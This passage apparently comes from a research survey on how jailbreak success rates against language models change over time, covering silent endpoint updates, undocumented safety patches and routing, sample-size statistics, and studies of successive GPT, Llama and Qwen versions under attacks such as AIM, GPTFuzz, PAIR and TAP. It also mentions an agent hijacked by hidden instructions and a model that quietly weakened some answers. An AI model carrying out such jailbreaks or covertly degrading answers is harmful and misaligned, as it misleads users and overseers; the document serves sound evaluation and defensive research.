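| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
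| All closed | 37 | 11.3 | 3 |

Open-weight models accounted for 92% of the suspected changes, but also for 80% of the endpoints. Their endpoints changed about 1.1 times per year of tracking, compared with about 0.3 times for closed models. The open-weight endpoints therefore seem to have been less stable, but the rate for closed models is based on only three suspected changes. The lack of detected changes at OpenAI is also limited evidence of stability, because a provider that changed each endpoint once every two and a half years would still have about a 6% chance of showing no change in 6.9 years of tracking. The study does not cover Anthropic or Google, so it provides no estimate for Claude or Gemini.

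The researchers wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about changes they had suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Neither confirmed or denied a particular change.

The result about open-weight models matters for jailbreak research because researchers often choose these models for reproducibility, which they can count on only if they run their own copy.

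### Whether safety has changed

A tester who rejects H₀ knows that something changed, but the change may have nothing to do with safety. Leshin and colleagues run a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time and compares the answers with a baseline. In December 2025, it detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. In November, nearly every check of the open-weight model Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra registered a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, registered none. DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues note that a change is hard to distinguish from constant instability when a provider spreads requests over varied hardware.

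The size and direction of a shift in ordinary text don't reveal what the provider did either. Dima and colleagues added a line to the instructions of Llama 3 70B saying it was the saddest model ever, and in a separate run a line saying it was the happiest. Each line began by telling the model to ignore what followed. The test easily detected both additions in samples of 3,000 book reviews. But both made the reviews more negative on average, so someone who saw only the reviews written under the "happiest" line would have guessed wrong about the instruction.

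These tests can also miss a safety change because their prompts are harmless. In log-probability tracking, the whole prompt is the letter "x". One letter can be enough to detect further training, which usually changes all of a model's output slightly. But a filter that acts only on questions about weapons would leave the reply to "x" unchanged, so the jailbreak success rate could fall by half without the monitor detecting a change.

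To find out whether safety has changed, the tester has to send the same jailbreak prompts on both dates and compare the success rates, with the same judge. This takes many more requests than people tend to expect. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed on each date is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. To tell a 30% success rate from 20%, the tester needs

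n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

prompts on each date. With 50 prompts, the tester would detect the same drop only about one time in five, and would usually report that nothing significant had happened.

Smaller differences need far larger samples. Telling 30% from 25% takes about 1,250 prompts on each date, and telling 3% from 2%, which is closer to the rates some recent models show, takes about 3,800. The formula also assumes that each prompt provides independent evidence, so 29 prompts sent ten times each don't count as 290 independent prompts.

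Comparing the results prompt by prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose 15% of the prompts worked on the first date and failed on the second, 5% did the reverse, and the rest gave the same result both times. The success rate still falls by 10 points, but McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose result changed, needs about 150 prompts instead of 290. The reduction depends on how consistently the model answers the same prompt, which the tester won't know in advance.

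A cheap monitor and a jailbreak test therefore work well together. A tester can run the jailbreak prompts at the start, monitor the endpoint every hour for a few dollars a year or less, and repeat the prompts when the monitor shows a change. Because the monitor can miss changes to filters, it makes sense to repeat the prompts at fixed intervals as well. If the monitor shows a change during a jailbreak test, the tester should report the answers from before and after the change separately.

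### Results recorded before monitoring began

All of these methods compare a later sample with an earlier one, and nobody can collect the earlier sample afterwards. Suppose researchers measure a jailbreak's success rate on a closed model in January, and someone else starts monitoring the endpoint in June. If the output stays stable until December, a jailbreak test that month probably describes the June system too. But the monitoring provides no evidence about January to May, so a silent update in those months could still explain a difference between the January and December scores.

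Border inputs from June don't help, because the ties depend on the exact parameters and may not have existed in January. Log-probabilities from January would help, but few jailbreak researchers have had a reason to save them. Saved text answers are more promising, since a researcher can resend the old prompts and compare the new answers with the old ones. This comparison needs thousands of answers and a full record of the prompts and settings, so a jailbreak study with a few hundred prompts falls well short. Even a clear difference would show only that the system changed between the two dates, not exactly when, how often or in which layer.

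Other people's monitoring records can sometimes fill the gap. Leshin and colleagues publish their results on a public website, and Chauvin writes that his group is still monitoring many APIs and plans to share live results. But such records cover only the endpoints that somebody chose to monitor, and only from the day monitoring began. DailyBench, which ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. For most jailbreak scores from 2023 and 2024, a reader has little more than the provider's announcements and scattered efforts such as the weekly tests by Liu and colleagues.

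A researcher can produce a reference sample from an open-weight model years later by running the published checkpoint, if the original settings are known. For a closed model, only the provider has the old weights and the deployment logs that could show which system answered on a given date.

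## Undocumented safety patches

Some changes made to a model while its name stays the same are safety patches, which are deliberate fixes for known attacks or harmful answers. A patch is meant to lower a jailbreak score, whereas new hardware might shift it by accident.

### Forms of safety patch

Providers can patch a system in five main ways, and a dated snapshot name would normally reveal only retraining.

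| Form | What the provider changes | Would a dated snapshot name reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's weights | Yes, if the provider gives new weights a new date |
| New system prompt | The instructions that come before the user's text | No |
| Block on known prompts | A list or filter that recognises particular jailbreaks | No |
| Updated classifier | A separate model that screens requests or answers | No |
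| Routing to a stricter model | Which model answers a suspicious request | No, though the response may name the model that answered |

Even retraining can go unnoticed in a consumer app. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's safety document *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) labels the two versions "gpt-5-aug-15" and "gpt-5-oct-3". Someone who recorded only "GPT-5 Instant" could not tell which version they had used.

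The narrowest patch blocks known jailbreak prompts by their wording, whatever the user asks for. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, inferred that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had an undisclosed safeguard because it refused known jailbreak prompts even when the attached question was a simple sum.

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading language model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A provider can retrain a small separate classifier much more often, so the fastest kind of patch doesn't change the model's name.

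### Fixes after outside testing

The best evidence of patching comes from the developers. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with two government bodies that test AI systems, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before they tried again. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further.

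A fix may change a system very quickly while its name stays the same. In July 2025, CAISI found an attack that took over ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The attack was not simply a jailbreak, because it combined ordinary software flaws with hidden instructions to the agent.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found weaknesses in its classifiers before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness.

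Neither company dates the individual classifier fixes, so a researcher with an August 2025 jailbreak score for GPT-5 can't tell which fixes were already in place. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the work led to security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

Anthropic documented a later patch much more precisely. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*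 called this a new version of Fable 5, but the model's name had not changed.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A jailbreak score can improve because a classifier recognises attacks better or because it blocks more of everything. To tell which, a tester would have to send a matching set of harmless requests and check whether refusals of those rose too.

Developers also loosen safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), dated 7 August, describes a retrained biology classifier that passes requests to a less capable model about 85% less often. Anthropic announced further changes along with new models in September, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

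Anthropic says the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful requests, as well as "dual-use" requests that could serve either research or weapons. If so, a test of clearly dangerous requests might produce about the same score in July and September. A test with many borderline requests could get more answers in September, which a strict judge would record as weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Any score for "Fable 5", including Franco's, therefore needs a test date.

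### Changes that users noticed first

OpenAI announced its routing of sensitive chats before introducing it, but gave no exact start date. On 2 September 2025, it said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen.

In late September, users noticed that some of their messages were going to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au, 2025), a user's self-published investigation, dates the discovery to 27 September. The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said that the router could switch models for a single message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement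 reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder notes that Turley described a wider scope than the original announcement did, covering sensitive and emotional topics in general.

By October, OpenAI (2025) had also changed which model received these conversations, sending them to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or automatic selection. A tester who tried self-harm requests in ChatGPT that autumn could have reached several models without changing any setting.

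Something similar happened in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a discussion thread from February 2026, a user posted a log in which the response named GPT-5.2 as the model. A statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, attributed such rerouting to cybersecurity checks and said that notices to users were still only planned. By the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described a notice in the product as well as the model name in the response log.

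Vaughan also writes that OpenAI may reroute every request from an account after repeated flags. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious API traffic can lead to a temporary loss of access to certain models. The later part of a long jailbreak test may therefore run under stricter conditions than the earlier part, even if OpenAI changes nothing for other customers.

Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that would have been harder to spot than a refusal or a reroute. The model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, which Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Willison, 2026). After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and promised to send flagged requests visibly to Claude Opus 4.8 instead (WinBuzzer, 11 June 2026).

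This was not a fix for a jailbreak. But if a provider treated jailbreaks the same way, a judge might see a cooperative but useless answer, and the tester could conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to help.

| Change | How it became public |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 cybersecurity classifier, July 2026 | Disclosed at once |
| Fable 5 biology classifier, August 2026 | Disclosed at once |
| Fixes after UK AISI and CAISI testing, up to September 2025 | Disclosed later, mostly without dates |
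| GPT-5 Instant update, 3 October 2025 | Jailbreak scores disclosed 24 days later |
| ChatGPT safety routing, September 2025 | Plan disclosed in advance; users inferred the start and wider scope, and OpenAI then confirmed them |
| Codex rerouting, February 2026 | Users saw it in logs before OpenAI added notices |
| GPT-3.5 safeguard, November 2023 | Only inferred |

These cases can't show how common undisclosed patches are, because a patch that the provider never mentioned and no user noticed would not be in the table.

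According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company's API now marks a response as a refusal when a classifier declines the request, and usually gives a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the customer has asked for declined requests to go to another model, the response also names the model that answered. Testers can therefore count the classifier's blocks separately from the model's own refusals, but they still can't see what the model would have written without the classifier.

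Multi-turn jailbreaks build up over several messages. Once such a conversation has moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, its later messages can go straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour. A tester who checks only which model wrote the first response could credit Fable 5 with refusals that came from Opus 4.8.

Scores can change substantially depending on how testers count requests that a classifier blocks and a second model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had declined, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. Jailbreak testers face the same choice, because the second model may still give a harmful answer to a request that the classifier blocks.

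### The argument that patches distort trends

The case against taking a falling jailbreak score at face value has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Published attacks reach developers.
2. Developers fix the attacks that reach them.
3. Later tests reuse those attacks.
4. A falling score may therefore show that developers have covered known prompts, without showing that their models resist jailbreaks in general.

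Published attacks almost certainly reach developers. In 2023, anyone could read JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Researchers also report their findings directly. Shen and colleagues sent theirs to OpenAI and four other organisations, though only one had acknowledged the findings by the time they submitted their paper. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

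The fixes of 2025 and 2026 support the second premise, but the conclusion still needs the word "may" because fixes can differ in scope. A classifier that recognises one technique does not stop other techniques, while a restructured set of safeguards could stop attacks that nobody has yet tried. The argument depends on how broad a typical fix is, and developers seldom give enough detail to judge that.

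Developers reuse known attacks in their own tests. OpenAI compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant by inserting known jailbreaks into harmful requests. The share of unsafe answers fell from 7.4% to 4.3% for requests about non-violent crime, and by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in the three other categories. OpenAI does not state how many prompts it used. An outside tester would need about 900 prompts on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop for non-violent crime.

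In this case, a broader change in the model's behaviour is probably a better explanation than a patch aimed at those particular jailbreaks. OpenAI designed the update to improve responses to people in distress, and the new version also did better on 12 of 13 categories of difficult requests in a separate test of disallowed content. These facts don't rule out the possibility that OpenAI also trained the model on the known jailbreaks.

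A simple calculation shows how little a test made up mostly of old attacks can reveal. Suppose all attacks succeed at a rate r before a patch. The developer knows a share w of the attacks in the test, and the patch stops a share c of their successes. It also stops a share g of the successes of attacks that the developer has never seen. The new score is

R = r × [1 − wc − (1 − w)g].

Suppose r is 40% and w and c are both 90%. If the patch does nothing against new attacks (g = 0), the score falls to 7.6%. If it stops every new attack (g = 1), the score falls to 3.6%. The two patched systems look similar on the test, but new attacks succeed 40% of the time against the first and never against the second.

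When developers compare successive models, the older model may also have been patched since its release. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI explains that the scores for earlier models come from their latest versions, so they may differ from the scores at launch. OpenAI runs these tests without system-level safeguards, so the scores reflect any retraining of the older model since release but not patches to separate filters.

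### Why closing known attacks still matters

Blocking known jailbreaks arguably benefits users, whatever its effect on the statistics. Many people who want a harmful answer will copy a prompt that already works. Shen and colleagues found that one of the most effective prompts they tested had been online for more than 240 days. When a provider blocks a prompt like that, everyone who would have copied it has to find another.

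A lower score on public prompts is good evidence that copying those prompts has become less useful, but much weaker evidence that a model can resist a skilled attacker who will keep searching until something works.

UK AISI has tried to measure how long it takes to find a working jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of its testing team, compares two models released six months apart. The team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the older model, using a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the newer one. The testers could look for new attacks, so blocking the public one would not have been enough to keep them out for seven hours. This is better evidence of broader resistance than fewer successes on a fixed list of attacks, although Davies calls time a rough measure and does not name the models.

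The improvement was also uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers about biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' targeted work on classifiers and training, not to models becoming more capable. The team still jailbroke every model it tested.

Test results are harder to interpret when testers help fix what they find. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities outside testers found for the launch, which leaves it unclear how hard the next ones are to find. OpenAI's account partly answers this by showing that new attacks had become harder to find, at least for biological misuse. Towards the end of the 2025 work, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal jailbreaks, and its attempts set off many warnings that could have led to a ban for an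 ordinary user.

### How attacks shift

The jailbreaks in circulation also change as attackers respond to patches. Piet and colleagues studied this change with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

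The researchers had to simulate part of this history. They collected 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat and drew ten jailbreaks for each day, sometimes favouring those with the most votes and sometimes those gaining votes fastest. This produced 3,000 of the 3,900 examples. These 3,000 used only 76 distinct jailbreaks, each combined with different harmful requests. The other 900 came from a collection of prompts that people had shared online, which the researchers checked by hand.

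The 5.5% probably understates how often the detector would miss a new jailbreak, because a popular prompt from the first month could reappear in later months, after the detector had learned to recognise it. The dataset also covers only manually written, single-message jailbreaks that work with many different requests.

Regular retraining solved most of the problem within these limits. Each week, the researchers had the detector label the new prompts and then retrained it on those labels. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. The unchanged detector caught 95.8% at the same false alarm rate. When the initial human-labelled data covered one week instead of a month, the retrained detector could not reach such a low false alarm rate.

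A provider that adopted this method would change its served system 52 times a year under the same model name, and might list these changes as routine maintenance even in a careful changelog. Two jailbreak tests run a month apart would involve different detectors, and the later detector might have been trained on prompts from the earlier test.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and colleagues also tested their weekly retrained detector on two kinds of attack missing from its training data. In both, a program searches for text that defeats a model's safeguards. Of the attack prompts that produced harmful answers, the detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A tester who used only familiar handwritten jailbreaks would have found the same detector almost perfect.

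## What tests of successive versions have found

Three studies have run the same jailbreaks against successive versions of a model. Newer versions often resisted the jailbreaks better, but some did worse, and a version could look strong against one attack but weak against another.

### One role-play jailbreak in 2023

The earliest of these studies, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. API customers could request either snapshot, so the study compared two known versions of each model and did not look for silent updates.

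The researchers compiled 100 sensitive questions that the models should not have answered directly. They sent each question on its own and also inside AIM, a role-play jailbreak that tells the model to act as an amoral chatbot. AIM had the most votes of any prompt on JailbreakChat. The researchers labelled every answer by hand, counting a success when the model answered the question directly.

| Snapshot | Question alone | Question inside AIM |
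|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

GPT-4's fall from 78% to 31% is far too large to be chance, but GPT-3.5's fall from 100% to 96% could easily be. GPT-3.5's March snapshot answered all 100 questions, and its June snapshot left four unanswered. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

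It is less clear why GPT-4 improved. OpenAI may have patched AIM, but GPT-4 also answered fewer of the plain questions, so the change probably affected more than that one prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI added a stronger safety layer.

GPT-4 had also become worse at following instructions. It obeyed a simple formatting instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. A role-play jailbreak is a set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may be harder to jailbreak this way without being safer in other respects.

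Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the model stays the same. When they ran an opinion survey twice on each GPT-3.5 snapshot, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this repeat test the closest published counterpart to its own check for false alarms, but notes that Chen and colleagues and several later drift studies do not report the smallest change they could have detected.

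### Ten GPT snapshots under automated attacks

Liu and colleagues made a much larger comparison, posting the first version of their study in 2023 and publishing the final one in March 2026. The study covers ten snapshots of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and several generations of two open-weight families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

The study used three automated attacks. GPTFuzz makes random changes to jailbreaks written by people. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt in response to the target's answers. TAP works similarly, but explores several lines of rewriting and screens the prompts before sending them. GPT-4 judged the answers under a loose rule that counted any relevant information, or even willingness to provide it, as a success.

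Liu and colleagues ran each test three times and reported the average share of requests that the model rejected. The attack success rates below are 100% minus those figures.

| Snapshot | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 85.6% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 43.8% | 63.7% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 75.0% | 76.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% |
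| GPT-4, June 2023 | 79.4% | 50.0% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 66.2% | 45.0% | 30.6% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 46.3% | 31.9% | 21.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 86.3% | 36.6% | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 78.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 54.4% | 78.1% | 72.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 45.0% | 77.5% | 65.0% | 28.1% |

Among the GPT-3.5 snapshots, the November 2023 version resisted all three attacks best, but its successor lost most of that improvement. GPT-4 improved twice, then became less resistant in April 2024, most sharply against GPTFuzz. Only GPT-4o improved with every snapshot.

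Averaged over the three attacks, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 82% on the first snapshot to 63% on the last. The average was lower for the older GPT-4, at 33% on the January 2024 snapshot and no more than 56% on any snapshot. A tester who looked only at GPT-4o would report steady progress and miss the large drop in resistance from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

Some of the smaller differences in the table are probably due to chance. The three runs of each test usually gave very similar results, but they used the same questions, so they don't show how much the rate would change with different ones. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/160, which suggests there were 160 questions. With that many, the margin of error for a measured rate of 50% is about 8 percentage points either way. GPT-4o's change from 78.1% to 77.5% under PAIR is well within that margin, while the 31-point rise under GPTFuzz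 between the last two GPT-3.5 snapshots is far outside it.

Liu and colleagues explain the strong result for November 2023 by pointing to safety systems that OpenAI announced that month. But the announcement was about GPTs, the custom chatbots that users can build inside ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about a snapshot in the API.

The same snapshot was also poor at following instructions. It often ignored the required answer format, and it scored 18.9% on labelling film reviews as positive or negative, while the other two GPT-3.5 snapshots scored 87.4% and 74.2%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 likewise resisted jailbreaks better and followed instructions worse than its predecessor.

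Liu and colleagues tested whether safety training could make a model both harder to jailbreak and worse at an unrelated task. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 on a safety dataset of about 20,000 examples. TAP's success rate fell from 84.4% to 9.4% and PAIR's from 83.1% to 13.7%, but GPTFuzz's fell only from 86.3% to 56.2%. Accuracy on the film reviews dropped from 83.8% to 52.2%. Safety training therefore had both effects in this one small model, though it protected far better against some attacks than others.

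### Llama and Qwen

The Llama results include base models and chat models. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat model has had further training to answer users and refuse harmful requests. Meta calls its chat-trained Llama 3 models "Instruct".

| Model | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, base | 37.5% | 75.8% | 56.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 17.5% | 11.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
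| Llama 2 7B, chat | 23.8% | 56.9% | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 38.7% | 65.0% | 59.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 31.9% | 41.2% | 31.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama 1 13B, base | 22.5% | 74.4% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 25.0% | 39.4% | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 32.5% | 45.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 1 65B, base | 25.6% | 78.1% | 68.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 41.9% | 63.7% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
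| Llama 2 70B, chat | 35.0% | 57.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 59.4% | 81.9% | 71.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, Instruct | 32.5% | 50.0% | 53.1% | 8.8% |

The base models' scores are hard to interpret as resistance. Llama 1 was not trained to refuse anything, yet its three sizes were scored as rejecting between 97% and 100% of the harmful questions when there was no attack. It is more likely that they continued the text without answering and the judge found nothing harmful. This could also explain why the smallest Llama 2 base model appears safer than the chat model built from it.

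The fairest comparison between generations is between the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. At the smaller size, Llama 3 did better under PAIR and TAP but worse under GPTFuzz. At 70B, it did better under PAIR, worse under TAP, and about the same under GPTFuzz. The written discussion of the results describes the Llama 3 base model as the most resistant of the 70B models to all three attacks, but its scores show that it was the least resistant.

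Larger models were not reliably safer either. TAP succeeded on 53.1% of questions with the 70B Instruct version of Llama 3 and 31.9% with the 8B version. This fits the earlier point from Huang and colleagues that small models may fail to follow complicated jailbreaks.

Qwen shows most clearly why a test needs attacks as well as plain harmful questions.

| Model | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | No attack |
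|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 88.1% | 83.8% | 82.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 86.3% | 83.1% | 84.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.7% | 83.1% | 83.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 3, 7B class | 86.3% | 81.9% | 81.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 77.5% | 82.5% | 81.2% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 90.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.4% | 84.4% | 76.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 91.2% | 65.2% | 64.4% | 78.1% |
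| Qwen 2 72B | 83.1% | 84.4% | 71.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 76.2% | 85.1% | 79.4% | 8.1% |

Among Alibaba's smallest models, the share of plain harmful questions that got a harmful answer fell from 75.0% to 9.4% over four generations. Under automated attacks, the rate stayed near 80% or above, so the models' improvement at refusing plain requests gave very little protection. Two of these attacks, PAIR and TAP, became more successful against the 72B models.

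The choice of summary statistic can also make a newer model look worse. Besides rejection rates, Liu and colleagues report a "performance drop rate". If C is the share of harmful questions that a model rejects without an attack, and R is the share it rejects under attack, the drop rate is

(C − R) / C.

The smallest Qwen 1.5 model rejected 25.0% of prompts without a jailbreak and 11.9% with GPTFuzz, a relative drop of 52%. For Qwen 3, the rejection rate fell from 90.6% to 13.7%, a relative drop of 85%. The newer model looks much worse by this measure, although it rejected slightly more of the jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its drop is larger only because it started from a much higher rejection rate.

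### Weekly tests of an alias

Liu and colleagues also tested the models served under the names "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4" every week, starting in late January 2024. They didn't have time to repeat every attack each week, so they tested only misclassification, in which small changes to a text or its instructions lead the model to mislabel the text.

Scores for "gpt-3.5-turbo" changed clearly between 12 and 19 February 2024. (The paper misprints the year as 2023, but the weekly tests began in 2024.) Accuracy on unaltered text fell on three of the five tasks, rose on one and stayed about level on the other. The timing matches the alias's move from the June to the January snapshot on 16 February, which OpenAI had announced, so the weekly tests detected a real change of model.

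A weekly jailbreak test that used only PAIR or TAP might have missed the switch from the June snapshot to the January one. In the GPT results above, PAIR succeeded 75.0% of the time on the June snapshot and 76.9% on the January one, and TAP succeeded 71.3% of the time on both. A test using GPTFuzz would have shown a moderate fall in success rate. Plain harmful questions would have shown the change most clearly, since their success rate dropped from 28.7% to 2.5%.

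The alias also went straight from the June snapshot to the January one, so anyone who tested only "gpt-3.5-turbo" would have missed the November snapshot, the most resistant of the three.

After the switch, GPT-3.5's weekly scores still changed slightly, and Liu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have kept making small updates. Ordinary variation in the answers could also explain these changes. GPT-4's scores barely changed.

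More recent evidence suggests that harmful behaviour can also change under a single model name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A study with only two test dates can't show when the change happened or whether it was gradual.

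### Eleven attacks on twelve models

JailMeter, the July 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, used the widest range of attacks. The researchers wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories such as self-harm and violence, and turned each into a jailbreak with 11 methods. Some methods use role-play, some hide the request in computer code, and some spread it over several messages. The researchers tested the resulting 660 jailbreaks on eight GPT models and four Llama models.

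Huang and colleagues' main contribution is a stricter judge. They count a jailbreak as successful only when the answer fully meets the original request. Many jailbreaks produce long answers that sound cooperative but contain little of what the attacker asked for. In one example, the model responded to a request for a harmful book with a list of writing tasks, such as outlining the main themes, but wrote none of the content.

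Their system first splits an answer into short pieces and picks out the ones that bear on the request. It then scores the selection for relevance (s_rel) and conciseness (s_con), both between 0 and 1, and combines them as

quality = s_rel − β(1 − s_con),

where β sets the penalty for unnecessary material. With a relevance of 0.9, a conciseness of 0.8 and β at 0.5, the quality is 0.8. The system revises the selection until the quality stops rising or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, and then decides whether the selected pieces answer the request completely. Because this takes about ten model calls per answer, the researchers trained a small model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, to do the whole job in one call. They used this smaller judge for the comparison of GPT and Llama models.

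The small judge agreed with human labels on 95.15% of 330 difficult answers. The researchers also tested the judging method that Liu and colleagues had taken from an earlier benchmark, this time with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It flagged 98.63% of the real successes, but only 23.61% of the answers it flagged were real successes. These percentages imply that it flagged about 305 of the 330 answers, although only 73 were real successes. The success rates that Liu and colleagues report are therefore probably too high, but their ranking of versions could still be right if the judge overcounted successes equally for all of them.

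Several attacks did much worse under this stricter judge than their inventors had reported. Huang and colleagues explain that repeated rewriting can change the request until the model is answering a different, less harmful question.

The way the researchers prepared the attacks may exaggerate the overall fall in success rates from older to newer models. When a method needed a model to write or refine prompts, they used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini wherever possible, then sent the finished prompts to all the targets. A prompt tuned to one model often works less well on another. If newer models differ more from those two than older models do, the results will overstate their resistance to an attacker who tunes prompts to them directly.

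The small judge was also trained on answers from the same two models, and all 330 answers in its accuracy test came from GPT-4o-mini, so it could be less accurate on newer models. Each combination of attack and model had only 60 questions, which gives a success rate of 50% a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The overall trend is much better supported than the difference between any two models under one attack.

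### Comparing the three studies

| | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 GPT snapshots | 10 GPT snapshots, 13 Llama models, 10 Qwen models | 8 GPT models, 4 Llama models |
| Harmful questions | 100 | Probably 160 | 60 |
| Attacks | 1, handwritten | 3, automated | 11, of several kinds |
| What counts as a success | A direct answer | Any relevant content or willingness to help | A complete answer |
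| Judge | The researchers | GPT-4 | A small model trained for the task |

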